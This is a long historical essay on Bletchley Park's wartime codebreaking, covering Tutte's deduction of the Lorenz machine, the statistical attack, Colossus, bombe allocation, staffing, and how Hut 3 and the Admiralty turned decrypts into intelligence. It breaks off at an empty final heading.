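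The depths of July 1941 yielded only short passages, because the codebreakers did not yet know what the messages were likely to contain and often could not tell which of the two texts belonged to which message. Then on 30 August an operator sent two very long messages with the same letters, HQIBPEXEZMUG. He had typed one message twice, with different spacing, misspellings and corrections. If he had typed it identically, the two transmissions would have been identical and of no use. The differences put one text ahead of the other, by more than a hundred characters after 3,976. John Tiltman could use what he had read in the leading text to predict the next letters of the other. He read both to the end of the shorter message and recovered 3,976 characters of key stream, a few of them doubtful.

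The Germans may have noticed the mistake. Traffic nearly stopped for a few days, and GC&CS recorded no more true depths that year.

### Tutte's deduction

GC&CS's Research Section spent the rest of 1941 trying to work out the design of the machine that produced this key stream. It wrongly assumed that each of the five streams of signals was a sum of short repeating patterns. About three months after Tiltman's success, the head of the section gave a copy of the key stream to Bill Tutte, a recent recruit, who had little faith in his own approach but "thought it best to seem busy".

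Tutte took the first signal of every character and wrote these dots and crosses in rows. If a wheel had contributed a repeating pattern, rows of the right length would line up the repeats vertically. The twelfth letter at the head of the messages took only 23 values and the others took 25, so he tested both periods at once with rows of 23 × 25 = 575. He found few vertical repeats but many on a diagonal, which meant the rows were one place too long. Rows of 574 gave many more vertical repeats. Since 574 is 2 × 7 × 41, he then tried rows of 41, which worked better still.

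The first stream turned out to be the sum of two patterns. One repeated every 41 places. The other would have repeated every 43, except that its wheel sometimes stood still while the rest of the machine moved on. The whole section then analysed the other four streams in the same way and found twelve wheels:

| Wheels | Number of positions | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One place after every character |
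| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All move one place together, or all stand still |
| Two motor wheels | 61, 37 | The 61-wheel moves after every character. A cross on it moves the 37-wheel, and a cross on the 37-wheel moves the psi wheels |

Each character of the key stream was the sum of a chi character and a psi character. The Germans could set each position on a wheel to dot or cross, so they could change the patterns without changing the machine.

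Tutte said that he found the clue with the first length he tried, and that it was an exaggeration to say he had worked out the whole machine himself. Later accounts make the work sound more laborious and solitary than it was. The University of St Andrews' obituary, *Bill Tutte*, describes four months' toil, and the Bill Tutte Memorial describes months of trying different lengths.

He also thought that the Germans would have got away with either the long depth or their choice of psi patterns if they had made only one of these errors. In 1941 the psi patterns contained long runs of dots and of crosses. These runs became longer when the wheels stood still, so neighbouring signals in the psi contribution were the same about three-quarters of the time. The section used this regularity to separate the two patterns. By March 1942 the Germans had changed the patterns so that neighbours matched only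 half the time. That month GC&CS intercepted three messages on one setting, which gave about a thousand characters of nearly perfect key stream, but the old method failed on it completely. Good and colleagues concluded that GC&CS would probably never have broken the machine without key stream from the earlier period.

### Reading messages by hand

GC&CS still had to find the wheel patterns, which at first changed daily for the motor wheels, monthly for the chi wheels and quarterly for the psi wheels. It then had to find the wheels' starting positions for each message, a task it called setting the message.

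In the spring of 1942 the section recovered the March wheel patterns from two messages whose twelve-letter indicators were almost the same. For May it found a method that needed no depth. Nearly all messages opened in the same way, so the section took several hundred of them and tabulated one signal near the start of each against the indicator letters for the relevant wheels. It pieced together the patterns from these tables shortly before the end of the month. It finished the July patterns before the 18th of that month and read current traffic for the first time.

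That month Alan Turing also found a way to recover the new patterns from an ordinary depth. He added each character of the key stream to the next one to get their difference. Where the psi wheels stood still, their two characters were the same and cancelled, so the difference came from the chi wheels alone. Turing picked a place and assumed that the psi wheels had stood still there. This gave him one sign on each chi wheel, which had to recur every 41, 31, 29, 26 or 23 places, and each recurrence suggested probable signs on the other wheels. If these suggestions agreed more often than expected by chance, he kept the assumption. Otherwise he tried the next place. The method originally needed at least 500 characters.

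A new section under Major Ralph Tester read nearly every message from July to October 1942. Then the Germans closed the link, opened two others, and replaced the twelve letters with a number that referred the receiver to a book of settings. From then on GC&CS could read only depths, so any message that an operator sent properly was safe. But German operators sent many depths, some with more than a dozen messages on one setting. In May 1943, as the German forces in Tunisia collapsed, Tester's section decoded over 1.4 million letters, a total it did not match until March 1944. The operators on the link from Rome to Tunis had largely stopped resetting their machines, presumably for lack of time.

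### The statistical attack

In November 1942 Tutte devised a way to find the wheel starting positions for a single message when the wheel patterns were known. The five chi wheels alone have 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23 possible starting positions, or about 22 million. Even the right position does not produce readable German, because the psi contribution remains. Tutte therefore needed a way to identify the right position without readable text, working on two wheels at a time.

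He began by differencing the message. The psi wheels stood still about 30% of the time, and each time their differences were dots in all five streams. When they moved, about 70% of their differences were crosses. Crosses therefore made up about half the psi differences in any single stream (0.7 × 0.7), so he could learn nothing from one stream alone. This balance resulted from the Germans' improvement to the patterns.

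Tutte therefore added the first two streams together. The psi wheels always moved or stood still together, so their differences in the two streams tended to match, and matching signals add up to a dot. When the wheels stood still the sum was always a dot. When they moved it was a dot with probability 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.58. Overall, the proportion of dots was

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.58) = 0.71, or about 70%.

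German text had a similar bias, largely because it contained many double letters, especially in the way operators typed punctuation. In one sample, 63% of the sums for the text were dots. The text and psi contributions together give a dot when both are dots or both are crosses:

(0.7 × 0.63) + (0.3 × 0.37) = 0.55.

So if the codebreaker removes the correct chi contribution from the differenced message, about 55% of what remains will be dots, compared with about half if he removes the wrong one. Only the first two chi wheels affect these two streams, so he has 41 × 31 = 1,271 positions to test instead of 22 million. Once he has set those two, he can find the other chi wheels one or two at a time with similar counts.

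In a 4,000-character message, a wrong position should score about 2,000 dots, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × ½ × ½), or about 32. The right position should score about 2,200, more than six standard deviations higher, while the best of the 1,270 wrong positions will probably reach only about 2,100. With 1,000 characters, the right position would score only 50 above chance, with a standard deviation of 16, and a wrong position could easily beat it. The method needed long messages because the bias grows in proportion to the length of the message, while the random variation grows only with its square root. The minimum length ranged from about 1,200 characters to over 6,000, depending on the motor wheel's pattern.

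The codebreakers misjudged doubtful scores at first. When a position scored four standard deviations above chance, the odds that it was right were nearer 3 to 1, according to Good and colleagues. A simple calculation gives 23 to 1, because a wrong position scores at least that high about once in 30,000 trials and there were 1,271 positions to test. But the true odds depend on how much more likely a right position is than a wrong one to produce the exact score observed. Staff wasted time on unpromising messages until they adopted the scoring system that Turing had developed for naval Enigma.

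Once the chi wheels were set, a person could do the rest by eye. An operator typed a full stop as four characters, which GC&CS wrote 5M89. If the psi wheels stood still for all four and contributed TTTT, the sum was JNKH, and experienced staff recognised such groups on sight. About ten characters of the psi contribution were enough to set the psi wheels.

Tutte extended the method to unknown wheel patterns. He entered the differenced signals in a grid of 41 by 31, with one cell for each pair of wheel positions. The codebreaker guessed a pattern for one wheel, found the pattern for the other that gave the most dots, and used that to improve the first, repeating these steps until neither pattern changed. Tutte succeeded with a message of 15,000 characters. The technique generally needed at least 4,000.

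### Heath Robinson and Colossus

Tutte tested his method with paper stencils, but it took far too long by hand to be of much use. Max Newman, a mathematician in the Research Section, proposed electronic counters, and in December 1942 GC&CS put him in charge of developing the machines.

The first machine, which staff called Heath Robinson, started work in June 1943. It used photoelectric cells to read two loops of punched paper tape, one holding the message and the other the wheel patterns. It combined them and counted the dots, and the tapes shifted by one place relative to each other on each circuit. In its first three months Newman's section never set more than three messages in a week. Tapes stretched and went out of alignment, one missing character ruined a run, and at first two operators had to copy the scores from a display as they flashed past. The section eventually spent about half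 its operating time on checks.

In December 1943 the Germans made the movement of the psi wheels depend partly on the message itself, through the fifth signal of the character two places earlier. They had tried this in the spring on the link to Tunis but gave it up because a single error in reception garbled everything that followed. With the change back in use, two messages that started from the same position produced different key streams. Bletchley Park could therefore no longer rely on depths, messages enciphered with the same key stream, which had been its main source of decrypts, and Newman's machines became essential.

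Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office Research Station in Dollis Hill, London, had designed part of Heath Robinson. For its successor, Colossus, he stored the wheel patterns in electronic valves, so only the message was on tape and there were no longer two tapes to keep in step. Colossus read 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, testing a 4,000-character message at 1,271 positions takes 17 minutes. The later machines tested five positions at once, which cut this to about three and a half minutes. Testing all 22 million positions would have taken even these machines nearly six weeks.

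The first Colossus arrived in February 1944 and immediately more than doubled the output. *The general report on Tunny* (Good, Michie and Timms, 1945) gives this February date for the installation, although its online catalogue entry gives December 1943. GC&CS ordered four more machines in March and raised the order to twelve at the end of April. Dollis Hill had promised the second machine by 1 June, and it started work at 8 a.m. that day. Five more followed between July and November, and the eighth, ninth and tenth in January, February and April 1945.

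### From understanding the machine to reading it regularly

| Date | Step | Approximate months since GC&CS understood the machine |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 1942 | GC&CS works out the wheel structure | 0 |
| July 1942 | It reads current traffic for the first time | 6 |
| End of October 1942 | The Germans drop the twelve letters, and only depths remain readable | 9 |
| November 1942 | Tutte devises the statistical method | 10 |
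| End of May 1943 | GC&CS begins to read the link between Berlin and Field Marshal Kesselring in Italy regularly | 16 |
| June 1943 | Heath Robinson starts work | 17 |
| December 1943 | The Germans put an end to depths | 22 |
| February 1944 | The first Colossus starts work | 24 |
| March 1944 | GC&CS breaks the link between Berlin and Field Marshal von Rundstedt in France | 26 |

Hinsley calls the link to Kesselring the first important one that GC&CS read regularly. He dates this to slightly before Heath Robinson's first run, so the early success must have come from depths and hand methods. By March 1944 depths had gone, so GC&CS needed machines to find the chi wheels on the link to von Rundstedt, which helped the Allies locate German divisions before the Normandy landings.

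Some of the delay came from building those machines, which took fourteen months from Newman's appointment to the first Colossus. The Germans caused much of the rest by changing their procedures, although nothing in the changes suggests they knew GC&CS was reading the traffic. In the summer of 1944 they made another major change and began altering all the wheel patterns daily instead of monthly. Breaking the patterns on a link now let GC&CS read one day's messages instead of a month's. This time GC&CS already had more Colossi on order, and in August, the first month of daily changes on nearly all links, it decoded more than in any previous month.

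## How single breaks became a daily supply of decrypts

Most Enigma settings changed every day, so GC&CS had to break the same keys again and again. A few gifted people could do this by hand for one or two keys, but reading dozens of keys a day took a large organisation, most of whose staff never broke a cipher.

Early in the war, Gordon Welchman proposed organizing the work at Bletchley Park into two pairs of huts. Hut 6 would break army and air force Enigma and pass the results to Hut 3 for intelligence work, while Hut 8 would do the same with naval Enigma for Hut 4. He took the proposal to Edward Travis, the deputy director of GC&CS, who backed it at once. According to Codes and Ciphers' *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park*, the arrangement stayed largely unchanged until the end of the war, and Welchman later called it probably his greatest contribution to the war effort. The sections kept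 their hut numbers as names after they moved into larger buildings.

### From the receiver to the decoding room

How many networks Hut 6 could follow depended first on the number of radio receivers. Fewer than 30 receivers were intercepting messages for it in the first half of 1940, 200 at the end of 1941 and 600 in the summer of 1944, according to *The History of Hut 6*, the section's official history. By 1944, stations in England, France and the Middle East and at the fronts were sending it 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day.

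The operators knew little about what they were copying, for security reasons. One at Sandridge complained in his union branch's journal, probably in late 1943, that sitting on a quiet frequency for hours was boring and that a little information in confidence would help. Grey and Sturdy cite this complaint alongside figures for January 1944, when Sandridge had a 35% success rate on international wireless traffic and another station, Hawklaw, had 64%. Low morale may explain some of the gap, but the stations may also have covered different routes.

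Codes and Ciphers' *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, a chapter from the report of an American army unit that ran bombes in England, describes how staff in Hut 6's Registration Room then sorted the messages by key. Most messages carried a discriminant, a short group of letters that identified the key for the German receiver and also for Hut 6. During 1943 the German army and then the air force abandoned discriminants everywhere, which made sorting harder.

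The sorted messages went to the codebreakers on duty, who formed an Air Watch and an Army Watch, or to a research section if Hut 6 could not yet break the key regularly. The watches' main task was to find cribs, mostly by reading earlier decrypts and noticing what the Germans repeated. *The History of Hut 6* gives an example from Orange, a key of the SS. From October 1942 a station in Kraków sent weather reports that ended with the next day's times of sunrise and sunset. Hut 6 looked up Kraków in the Nautical Almanac and worked out the times, which gave it a crib of about 50 letters. It tried to finish by eight the next morning, because a report on the weather at the Eastern Front went to the prime minister's desk every day.

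German operators also sometimes sent the same message on two keys. If Hut 6 had broken one key, it had the exact text of a message on the other, so one break could lead to several more.

A codebreaker turned the crib into a menu, and Hut 6's Machine Room sent it by telephone or teleprinter to one of the outstations where most of the bombes were. In the American unit, each machine had one person to operate it and another to check its stops. When a stop led to the full settings, typists in the Decoding Room typed every message on that key for that day into Typex machines, which were British cipher machines adapted to work like an Enigma.

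The decrypts then went to Hut 3, passing through the watch on the way because the codebreakers needed them to find the next cribs. When there was a gap in the supply, commanders lost that day's intelligence, and the codebreakers might miss a change in the wording of a routine report that stopped their crib from working.

Hut 8 worked on the navy's keys in much the same way, but it used Banburismus to reduce the number of rotor orders before it asked for a bombe. It also relied on a punched-card section run by a Mr Freeborn.

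### Sharing out the bombes

GC&CS never had enough bombes to run every promising menu, so it had to decide which keys to prioritise. Major Manisty of Hut 6 allotted the machines, using time sheets that the outstations sent in every day. Hut 6 judged the relative value of the keys from gradings that the intelligence staff issued periodically. The National Archives catalogue lists a volume on the reasons for these priorities, *Operational History of Hut 3 Intelligence Guidance to Cryptography and Interception*.

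Hut 6 and Hut 8 shared the bombes, and Hut 8's share of the work fell sharply. Hut 8 accounted for 38% of the jobs on the standard bombes in May 1943 and about 1% in December 1944. On the faster special machines, it ran 628 of 648 jobs in October 1943 and 575 of 2,241 in August 1944. Bombes built for the war at sea thus became available for the campaign in France.

Hut 6 had limited bombe time to divide among keys. In the spring of 1942 the codebreakers discovered that SS stations were sending Berlin daily returns of prisoner numbers in concentration camps, in a simple code that replaced the ten digits with ten letters. The Germans had taken those letters from the day's plugboard settings for Orange, the SS key. The figures were easy to solve, and solving them revealed part of the Orange settings. The remaining search was so small that it could run on a spare part of a bombe already working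 on another job. From May 1942 to January 1943 Hut 6 broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month.

At the end of January 1943 the Germans moved the returns to land lines. Hut 6 could perhaps have kept breaking Orange regularly by testing every possible variation of the weather report, but the key did not rank high enough to justify the machine time. From February to August Hut 6 broke the key for only about seven days a month. In September and October receivers were also short, and Hut 6 stopped intercepting Orange.

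This seems a sound way to serve commanders in the field, but nobody can grade a key properly before someone has read it. In the spring of 1944 a Hut 6 codebreaker noticed some carelessly chosen message keys in the traffic of an obscure German group, and he broke a day's messages without any reason to think they mattered. The messages concerned test firings of the V-2, the rocket that Germany began to launch at London that September. Hut 6 named the key Corncrake and tried a series of long shots to break more of it. According to the section's history, it could attempt this only because by then it had considerable spare bombe capacity.

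### More and faster machines

The British Tabulating Machine Company, which made punched-card equipment at Letchworth, built the bombes under its chief engineer, Harold Keen. *Historical background*, an edited version of the bombe section's report from the end of the war, dates the first machine, Victory, to 14 March 1940. The naval codebreakers used it, and it did not yet have Welchman's diagonal board. The first machine with the board arrived on 8 August.

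The number of bombes grew at nearly the same rate as the number of keys that Hut 6 had broken at least once:

| End of | Bombes | Keys broken by Hut 6 since January 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 | 8 |
| 1941 | 16 | 25 |
| 1942 | 49 | 61 |
| 1943 | 99 | 108 |
| 1944 | 192 | 170 |
| War in Europe | 211 | 181 |

This does not prove that the machines produced the breaks, because Germany was also creating more keys to break. Hut 6's monthly total of breaks rose faster than either column, from 79 in one month of 1941 to 945 in one month of the second half of 1944.

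GC&CS spread the bombes over several outstations for security. From March 1941 it staffed them mainly with members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, and trained nearly 3,000 Wrens in all. When the war in Europe ended, 1,676 Wrens and 263 men were running and maintaining the bombes. Bletchley Park's *6 facts about the bombe* describes the work as boring and oppressive, with long shifts in dark, stuffy rooms.

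By the section's count, the bombes did 36,002 jobs during the war, and 20,414 of them gave the settings. The section put its efficiency at 97.6%, which appears to compare those successes with only the 505 answers that the machines or operators missed. It leaves out some 15,000 jobs that failed for other reasons, such as a wrong crib. So the machines and operators were very reliable, but more than two jobs in five produced nothing.

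The machines also got faster. In early 1943 a run took 16 minutes. A new type that arrived that March, with a fourth set of wheels, could do a three-wheel run in a minute and a half. Better management helped too. From 1943 Hut 6 recorded how long each job waited at every stage, and its history credits this record, together with better communications, with much of the improvement that followed. Between August 1943 and December 1944 the number of standard bombes doubled from about 66 to 131, while the monthly total of jobs they completed rose 2.6 times, from 7,975 to 20,887. (These monthly figures apparently count a job again for each machine that worked on it, so they do not match the section's total for the whole war.)

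American help came late but was substantial. The first Americans joined Hut 6 in 1943. In March 1944 the US Army's 6812th Signal Security Detachment took over ten bombes at Eastcote, near London, working in four watches of 30 men. By the end of the war in Europe it had solved 425 Enigma keys, according to its own report, *The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1944). The US Navy had its own bombes in America (Wilcox). Hut 6 sent the Navy jobs with short cribs, which took a lot of machine time. These jobs often piled up, so the Orange key might go unbroken for weeks before the settings for several days were found at once.

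### Finding the staff

Before the war, GC&CS used its university contacts to pick out about 60 suitable men, some of whom took a course in codebreaking. All of the men had joined by the time war broke out. This method worked because the universities were small enough for a few professors to know who was good and who could be trusted, but it could not supply thousands of typists, machine operators and mechanics.

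To find staff, GC&CS turned to the armed forces, the Foreign Office, the Post Office and the Ministry of Labour, which could direct civilians to a job. Grey and Sturdy found that the supply of codebreakers was generally adequate, but bombe mechanics, skilled radio operators and clerical supervisors were harder to get. Conscription also took away existing staff, at one point including Welchman. After that, the authorities agreed to exempt any man whom Travis declared essential.

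The staff grew from about 200 in September 1939 to 1,576 in March 1942 and 8,743 at the end of 1944. The 1942 figure understates the early growth because the diplomatic and commercial sections were moving to London around then, and there may have been 2,500 people before they left. Other estimates for the peak exceed 10,000. Grey and Sturdy explain that the total depends on who counts as a member, since Bletchley Park drew people from the three services, the Foreign Office, the Post Office and the security services, and much of the work took place elsewhere.

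Perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 staff did high-level work such as codebreaking, translation, research and assessing intelligence. Women made up about three-quarters of all staff but a far smaller share of this group. Grey and Sturdy have no exact figure for that share, but note that only three of the 32 contributors to a well-known volume of recollections, mostly about high-level work, were women.

All these people needed housing, food and transport. In July 1944 the administration had about 4,000 staff in billets, and the armed services housed another 4,000. The administration served over 30,000 meals a week and employed 115 drivers. Around 40 buses carried staff in and out for each shift.

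### The letter to Churchill

In the autumn of 1941 Bletchley Park was much shorter of staff than of machines. On 21 October Turing, Welchman and two colleagues, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote directly to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, who had visited a few weeks earlier. They said they had plenty of bombes, thanks to Travis, but had failed for months to get enough staff through the normal channels. *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004) gives the full text.

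| Work held up | Effect | What the four asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Freeborn's punched-card section had stopped night shifts | At least twelve hours' delay every day in finding the naval keys | About 20 untrained women clerks |
| Hut 6 could not decode all its Middle East messages | Some traffic had gone undecoded since May | About 20 trained typists |
| Codebreakers had to test the bombes' results themselves | Skilled staff lost time, though output had not yet suffered | The Wrens promised in July |

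They also warned that the army might call up skilled men in Freeborn's section and at the factory that made the bombes.

Milner-Barry took the letter to 10 Downing Street by taxi and handed it to Churchill's parliamentary secretary. The next day Churchill told General Ismay, his chief military assistant, to "make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". Ismay replied on 18 November that Bletchley Park's needs were being met very rapidly, though not yet completely (The National Archives, *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*).

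Milner-Barry remembered that difficulties began to disappear almost from that day, and that the bombes came faster too. The letter probably deserves more credit for the staff than for the machines. GC&CS had decided some months before to increase the number of bombes and employ Wrens, and the four men had no complaint about the supply of machines. The case shows how much depended on cheap labour. Britain had solved the mathematics of naval Enigma and built the machines, but it was losing half a day on every key because it lacked about 20 clerks.

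### The change of leadership in 1942

In March 1942 Travis replaced Alastair Denniston as head of Bletchley Park, and Denniston went to London with the diplomatic section. Travis ran Bletchley with a more elaborate structure of directors. Grey and Sturdy connect the change with the growing workload. German radio traffic was increasing, and methods that worked on one key often worked on others. Ralph Bennett, an intelligence officer who left for North Africa in 1942 and came back in 1943, recalled that he had left "a group of enthusiastic amateurs" and returned to a professional organisation.

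Several accounts compare the resulting operation to a factory; Carter's *The Turing Bombe* (University of Auckland) likens it to an industrial production line. Parts of it were run like one. In the Typex room, where the work was dull and the staff had not chosen it, managers recorded the output of each shift, each machine and each woman, and reassigned people accordingly.

Senior people at the time were less impressed by the design. *Decoding Organization* quotes a March 1943 memorandum by Nigel de Grey, the deputy head. He imagined someone proposing to dress some of the staff in black and some in white, put each group under different rules, make everyone answer to two masters, and give them tools that were not quite what they wanted. "Any ordinary tribunal would order you to take a rest cure in an asylum," he wrote. Yet Bletchley Park worked this way, and he acknowledged that it had been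 very successful. After the war he wrote that its relations with the armed services had consisted almost entirely of quarrels caused by bad organisation.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The factory was the path a message took through the huts, which Welchman had designed. The muddle was in the unplanned arrangements over who employed people, who could give them orders and who controlled the intercept stations. Inside the codebreaking huts, rank counted for little. An American officer in Hut 6 recalled that a major might work under a lieutenant or a younger civilian if that person was better at the job. Grey and Sturdy believe that people cooperated so well because the chain of command was loose, but they leave the evidence for another paper.

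The production line also had faults. An American unit history reproduced by Codes and Ciphers criticises Hut 6 for using codebreakers on routine work. One member of each watch did nothing but record the openings of messages, a task the Americans would have given to clerks or punched-card machines. Hut 6 gave none of the work of making menus to full-time staff until a few months before the end of the war.

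### What GC&CS could prepare before a break

GC&CS could do much of the preparation without having read any German messages. It could buy a house, make a list of academics and plan how messages would move between huts. The engineering was also partly ready. *WW2 and the Bombes* traces Keen's design for the bombe to ideas he had used in tabulating machines that his company launched in 1935. The first bombe, Victory, arrived about two months after GC&CS first broke a wartime key, so GC&CS had almost certainly ordered it before that break.

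Other things could come only after the first breaks. Hut 6 built up its stock of cribs from decrypts, and the intelligence staff could grade the keys only after reading messages enciphered with them. GC&CS also needed results to make its case for more people, but results were not always enough. In October 1941, after a year and a half of regular decrypts, the officials who allocated labour still did not understand how important the work was, and secrecy probably made it harder for them to do so.

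Receivers and bombes were an intermediate case. Britain could have bought more of them earlier, but in 1940 nobody knew that there would be more than a hundred keys to attack or that the U-boats would add a fourth rotor. Buying early would have been safer, but it would have meant paying for capacity that might prove useless.

The quick success against naval Enigma in the summer of 1941 depended on long preparation. When the captured keys ran out, Hut 8 could keep reading the traffic because GC&CS had started building bombes more than a year earlier.

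## How decrypts became intelligence and reached commanders

A commander could do little with a raw decrypt from Hut 6. Intercept operators missed letters when reception was poor, so the German text had gaps and errors. German staff officers abbreviated heavily and wrote for colleagues who already knew which units and places they meant. F. L. Lucas, a Cambridge scholar who worked in Hut 3, said the material was "rarely intelligible with ease" and at worst meant nothing even to the best German scholar.

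Hut 3, which interpreted the army and air force decrypts, began in January 1940 with four people, who quarrelled for the next two years. One of them, the liaison officer with the War Office, knew no German. The quarrels ended only in July 1942, when Edward Travis put Eric Jones in sole charge. Jones was a former textile businessman whom the Air Ministry had sent to investigate.

### One message in Hut 3

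American soldiers who served at Bletchley Park described Hut 3's procedure in a unit history that Codes and Ciphers reproduces. Suppose that in 1944 an SS armoured division radios that its battle headquarters has moved to the French town of Dreux, but the British operator catches only part of the town's name. The decrypt contains GEFSTD, short for *Gefechtsstand* (battle headquarters), followed by DR and some garbled letters.

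| Step | Who does it | What happens to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The head of the watch, known as Number 1, or his deputy | He judges it urgent and gives it to one of three to five watchkeepers. Less urgent decrypts go to back-room watches |
| Correction | A watchkeeper | He writes out the abbreviation in full and suggests DREUX for the damaged name |
| Translation | The watchkeeper | He puts the text into English, and Number 1 checks it |
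| Index check | The watchkeeper and a military adviser | They look up the division's earlier locations to see whether Dreux is plausible |
| Comment | The adviser | He shows how sure Hut 3 is of the name and adds any explanation after the word "Comment" |
| Dispatch | The adviser | He drafts a signal to the commands concerned, with a priority from Z (lowest) to ZZZZZ |

Only the damaged name comes from a real message. When a name was damaged like this, Hut 3's rules required an officer to write "slight indications Dreux", "fair indications Dreux" or "strong indications Dreux" rather than just "Dreux", so that the commander knew how far to rely on it.

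The main watch worked around the clock in eight-hour shifts. Hut 3 sent about 100,000 signals to commands during the war, while less urgent reports went by pouch. Churchill received a selection every day and, according to Codes and Ciphers, often complained about the literary style.

Hut 3's rule was to report facts and leave estimates of German intentions to others. After the war in Europe, a US Army study, now in the NSA's records, collected the experiences of the officers who had handled Ultra at the Army's field headquarters. Only one of them objected to the rule, but they had more trouble with the wording of the signals. One British adviser wrote that a depot "disposed of" a quantity of fuel, meaning that it had the fuel available, and some of the Americans did not understand him. Signals also gave map references without making clear whether they came from the German text or were Hut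 3's guesses.

Most messages never became a signal. *The Origin and Development of 3-US*, Lieutenant Colonel Hilles's history of the American section in Hut 3, reports that about 50 intercepted messages a day came from the diplomatic codebreakers in London, and perhaps one of these was worth sending to commanders in the field. At their peak, messages from Japanese military attachés added another 50 or 60 a day, which yielded less than one signal a day.

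### The indexes

Messages that nobody sent on were still useful because Hut 3 filed their contents. Lead and Gold's *Britian's secret weapon in the war against Hitler* (2015), a blog post based on the memoir of Peter Calvocoressi, who headed Hut 3's air section, describes his index. On every shift, indexers underlined the key words in each decrypt and copied them onto cards. They recorded people, places, units, weapons, code words, scientific terms and special subjects such as oil. GC&CS photographed the cards and kept the copies elsewhere in case a bomb hit Bletchley Park.

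The main product of these cards was the German order of battle, a list of units with their strength, commanders and locations. Suppose one message grants leave to a Captain Müller of a certain regiment, and six weeks later another records that he has signed for fuel at a depot near Caen. Neither message would interest a general, but together they suggest that the regiment has moved to Caen. If the regiment's card shows that it belongs to an armoured division, the staff have a reason to look for the rest of the division nearby. But the captain might have changed regiments, so the staff needed many messages that pointed to the same place.

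The best test of the method came just before the Normandy landings, when the Allies estimated the number, identity and location of 58 German divisions in the west. Hinsley found only two errors that mattered to the operation. Agents, the French resistance and air photographs also contributed. But the staff could interpret the decrypts of early 1944 so well because they had been filing information on the German air force since the spring of 1940 and on the army since the autumn of 1941.

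An ally could not have copied Hut 3 quickly, even with every decrypt. The Americans considered setting up their own version but dropped the idea. The unit history reproduced in Codes and Ciphers calls that decision fortunate, because watchkeepers and advisers took so long to train and because nobody could have corrected, translated or interpreted the messages without the indexes Bletchley Park had built since 1939.

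Ultra officers at American headquarters kept their own smaller records. One officer with an air command had a card for every airfield and a sheet for every German flying unit. The US Army study estimates that officers used only 5 to 10% of such entries, but it considers the waste inevitable because an officer who needed an old fact usually needed it at once and had no time to ask Hut 3.

During the Normandy campaign, a captured German fighter pilot said that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The intelligence officer of an American air wing, who did not receive Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay immediately. The Ultra officer at the headquarters above him remembered a decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay and Lonrai. He also knew from Ultra that the Germans had dug trenches across the field at Lessay and ploughed it up.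 He advised against the raid, and a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the area around Essay instead. The photographs showed airfields at Essay, Lonrai and Barville, and the Americans attacked all three the next day.

### The navy's route

Hut 4, Hut 3's naval counterpart, had a simpler task because it had one main customer. It sent full translations by teleprinter to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre in London. The Admiralty was an operational headquarters as well as a ministry, so it could order a convoy to change course within hours of reading a decrypt. The War Office and the Air Ministry instead gave a commander in Egypt or Italy a general aim and left him to decide how to achieve it, so Hut 3 had to get its intelligence to his headquarters as well as to London.

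The Admiralty had learned from a failure in the First World War. Its codebreakers in Room 40 could not send their results directly to the fleet and had to give them to the Operations Division, whose officers had no training in intelligence. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, these officers failed to pass vital information to the fleet's commander, Admiral Jellicoe. Before the next war, Norman Denning, a naval officer, planned the Operational Intelligence Centre to analyse all information about enemy ships and distribute the results.

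The naval section at Bletchley Park, which included Hut 4, grew from five people to more than 500. David Kenyon writes in Get History's *Tackling the Mythology of the Arctic Convoys* that the section nearly always gave the Admiralty some warning of where U-boats were forming a patrol line against convoys to the Soviet Union, and how many there were. Decrypted reports from German reconnaissance aircraft often showed whether the Germans had found a convoy and whether they had lost it again.

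The absence of messages could also be evidence. The German naval command controlled its large ships in Norway so closely that any sailing produced radio traffic to approve the movement and arrange minesweepers and air cover. Without such traffic, the ships were probably still in harbour. In July 1942 the Admiralty feared that the battleship Tirpitz was about to attack convoy PQ-17 and ordered the merchant ships to scatter. Tirpitz never attacked, but U-boats and aircraft hunted down the scattered ships, and only 11 of 34 got through. Kenyon considers the lack of supporting radio traffic arguably crucial here. Because the naval route was fast, a misjudgement in London could also reach the ships quickly.

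### The Submarine Tracking Room

The Submarine Tracking Room, part of the Operational Intelligence Centre, kept a running estimate of where the U-boats were and where they were going. Its best-known member was Rodger Winn, a London barrister who had volunteered as a civilian. Childhood polio had left him with a twisted spine and a limp, and the armed services had rejected him. HistoryNet attributes his rapid success to his legal training and fluent German, and quotes a British observer who thought that outsiders like Winn were better able to resist "cooking raw intelligence" to suit their superiors.

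Decrypts were one of several sources. Pen and Sword Books' *Very Special Intelligence*, a history of the centre, also lists direction-finding, secret reports of U-boats leaving French ports, and information from the Americans and Canadians, and notes that these often contradicted each other. The staff had to reconcile them. If an agent reported that a U-boat had left port, and a decrypt two days later showed that it had been ordered to a patrol line in mid-Atlantic, the staff could calculate when it would arrive and which convoys would cross its path. The Admiralty could then send those convoys around the line, a practice called evasive routing.

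Such an estimate also made late decrypts more useful. If a decrypt gave a U-boat's position from three days earlier, the tracking room could combine it with the boat's speed and orders to judge where the boat was now. An escort captain would not have known where to look from the old position alone.

### Norway and France, 1940

The army and air force had no such centre when the first decrypts arrived in volume. Hut 3 had been open for only three months when Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. This helps explain why, as Hinsley found, the forces could make no practical use of the decrypts from Norway and France.

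To send a decrypt's contents to a general in France, GC&CS needed a cipher the Germans could not read, because if they broke the British signal they would learn that Britain was reading Enigma. Someone in France also had to receive the message, guard it and explain it to a commander who had never seen anything like it. In 1940 a small liaison unit joined the British army in France, and another joined the air force there. These units could deliver messages but lacked the months of experience and indexing needed to interpret them.

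Decision-makers also sometimes disregarded intelligence that reached them. From January 1941, Ultra gave better information about the German build-up against Greece than agents and attachés did. Hinsley thinks it might have shown that no force Britain could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. The British decided, for various reasons, not to take the intelligence into account.

### Special Liaison Units

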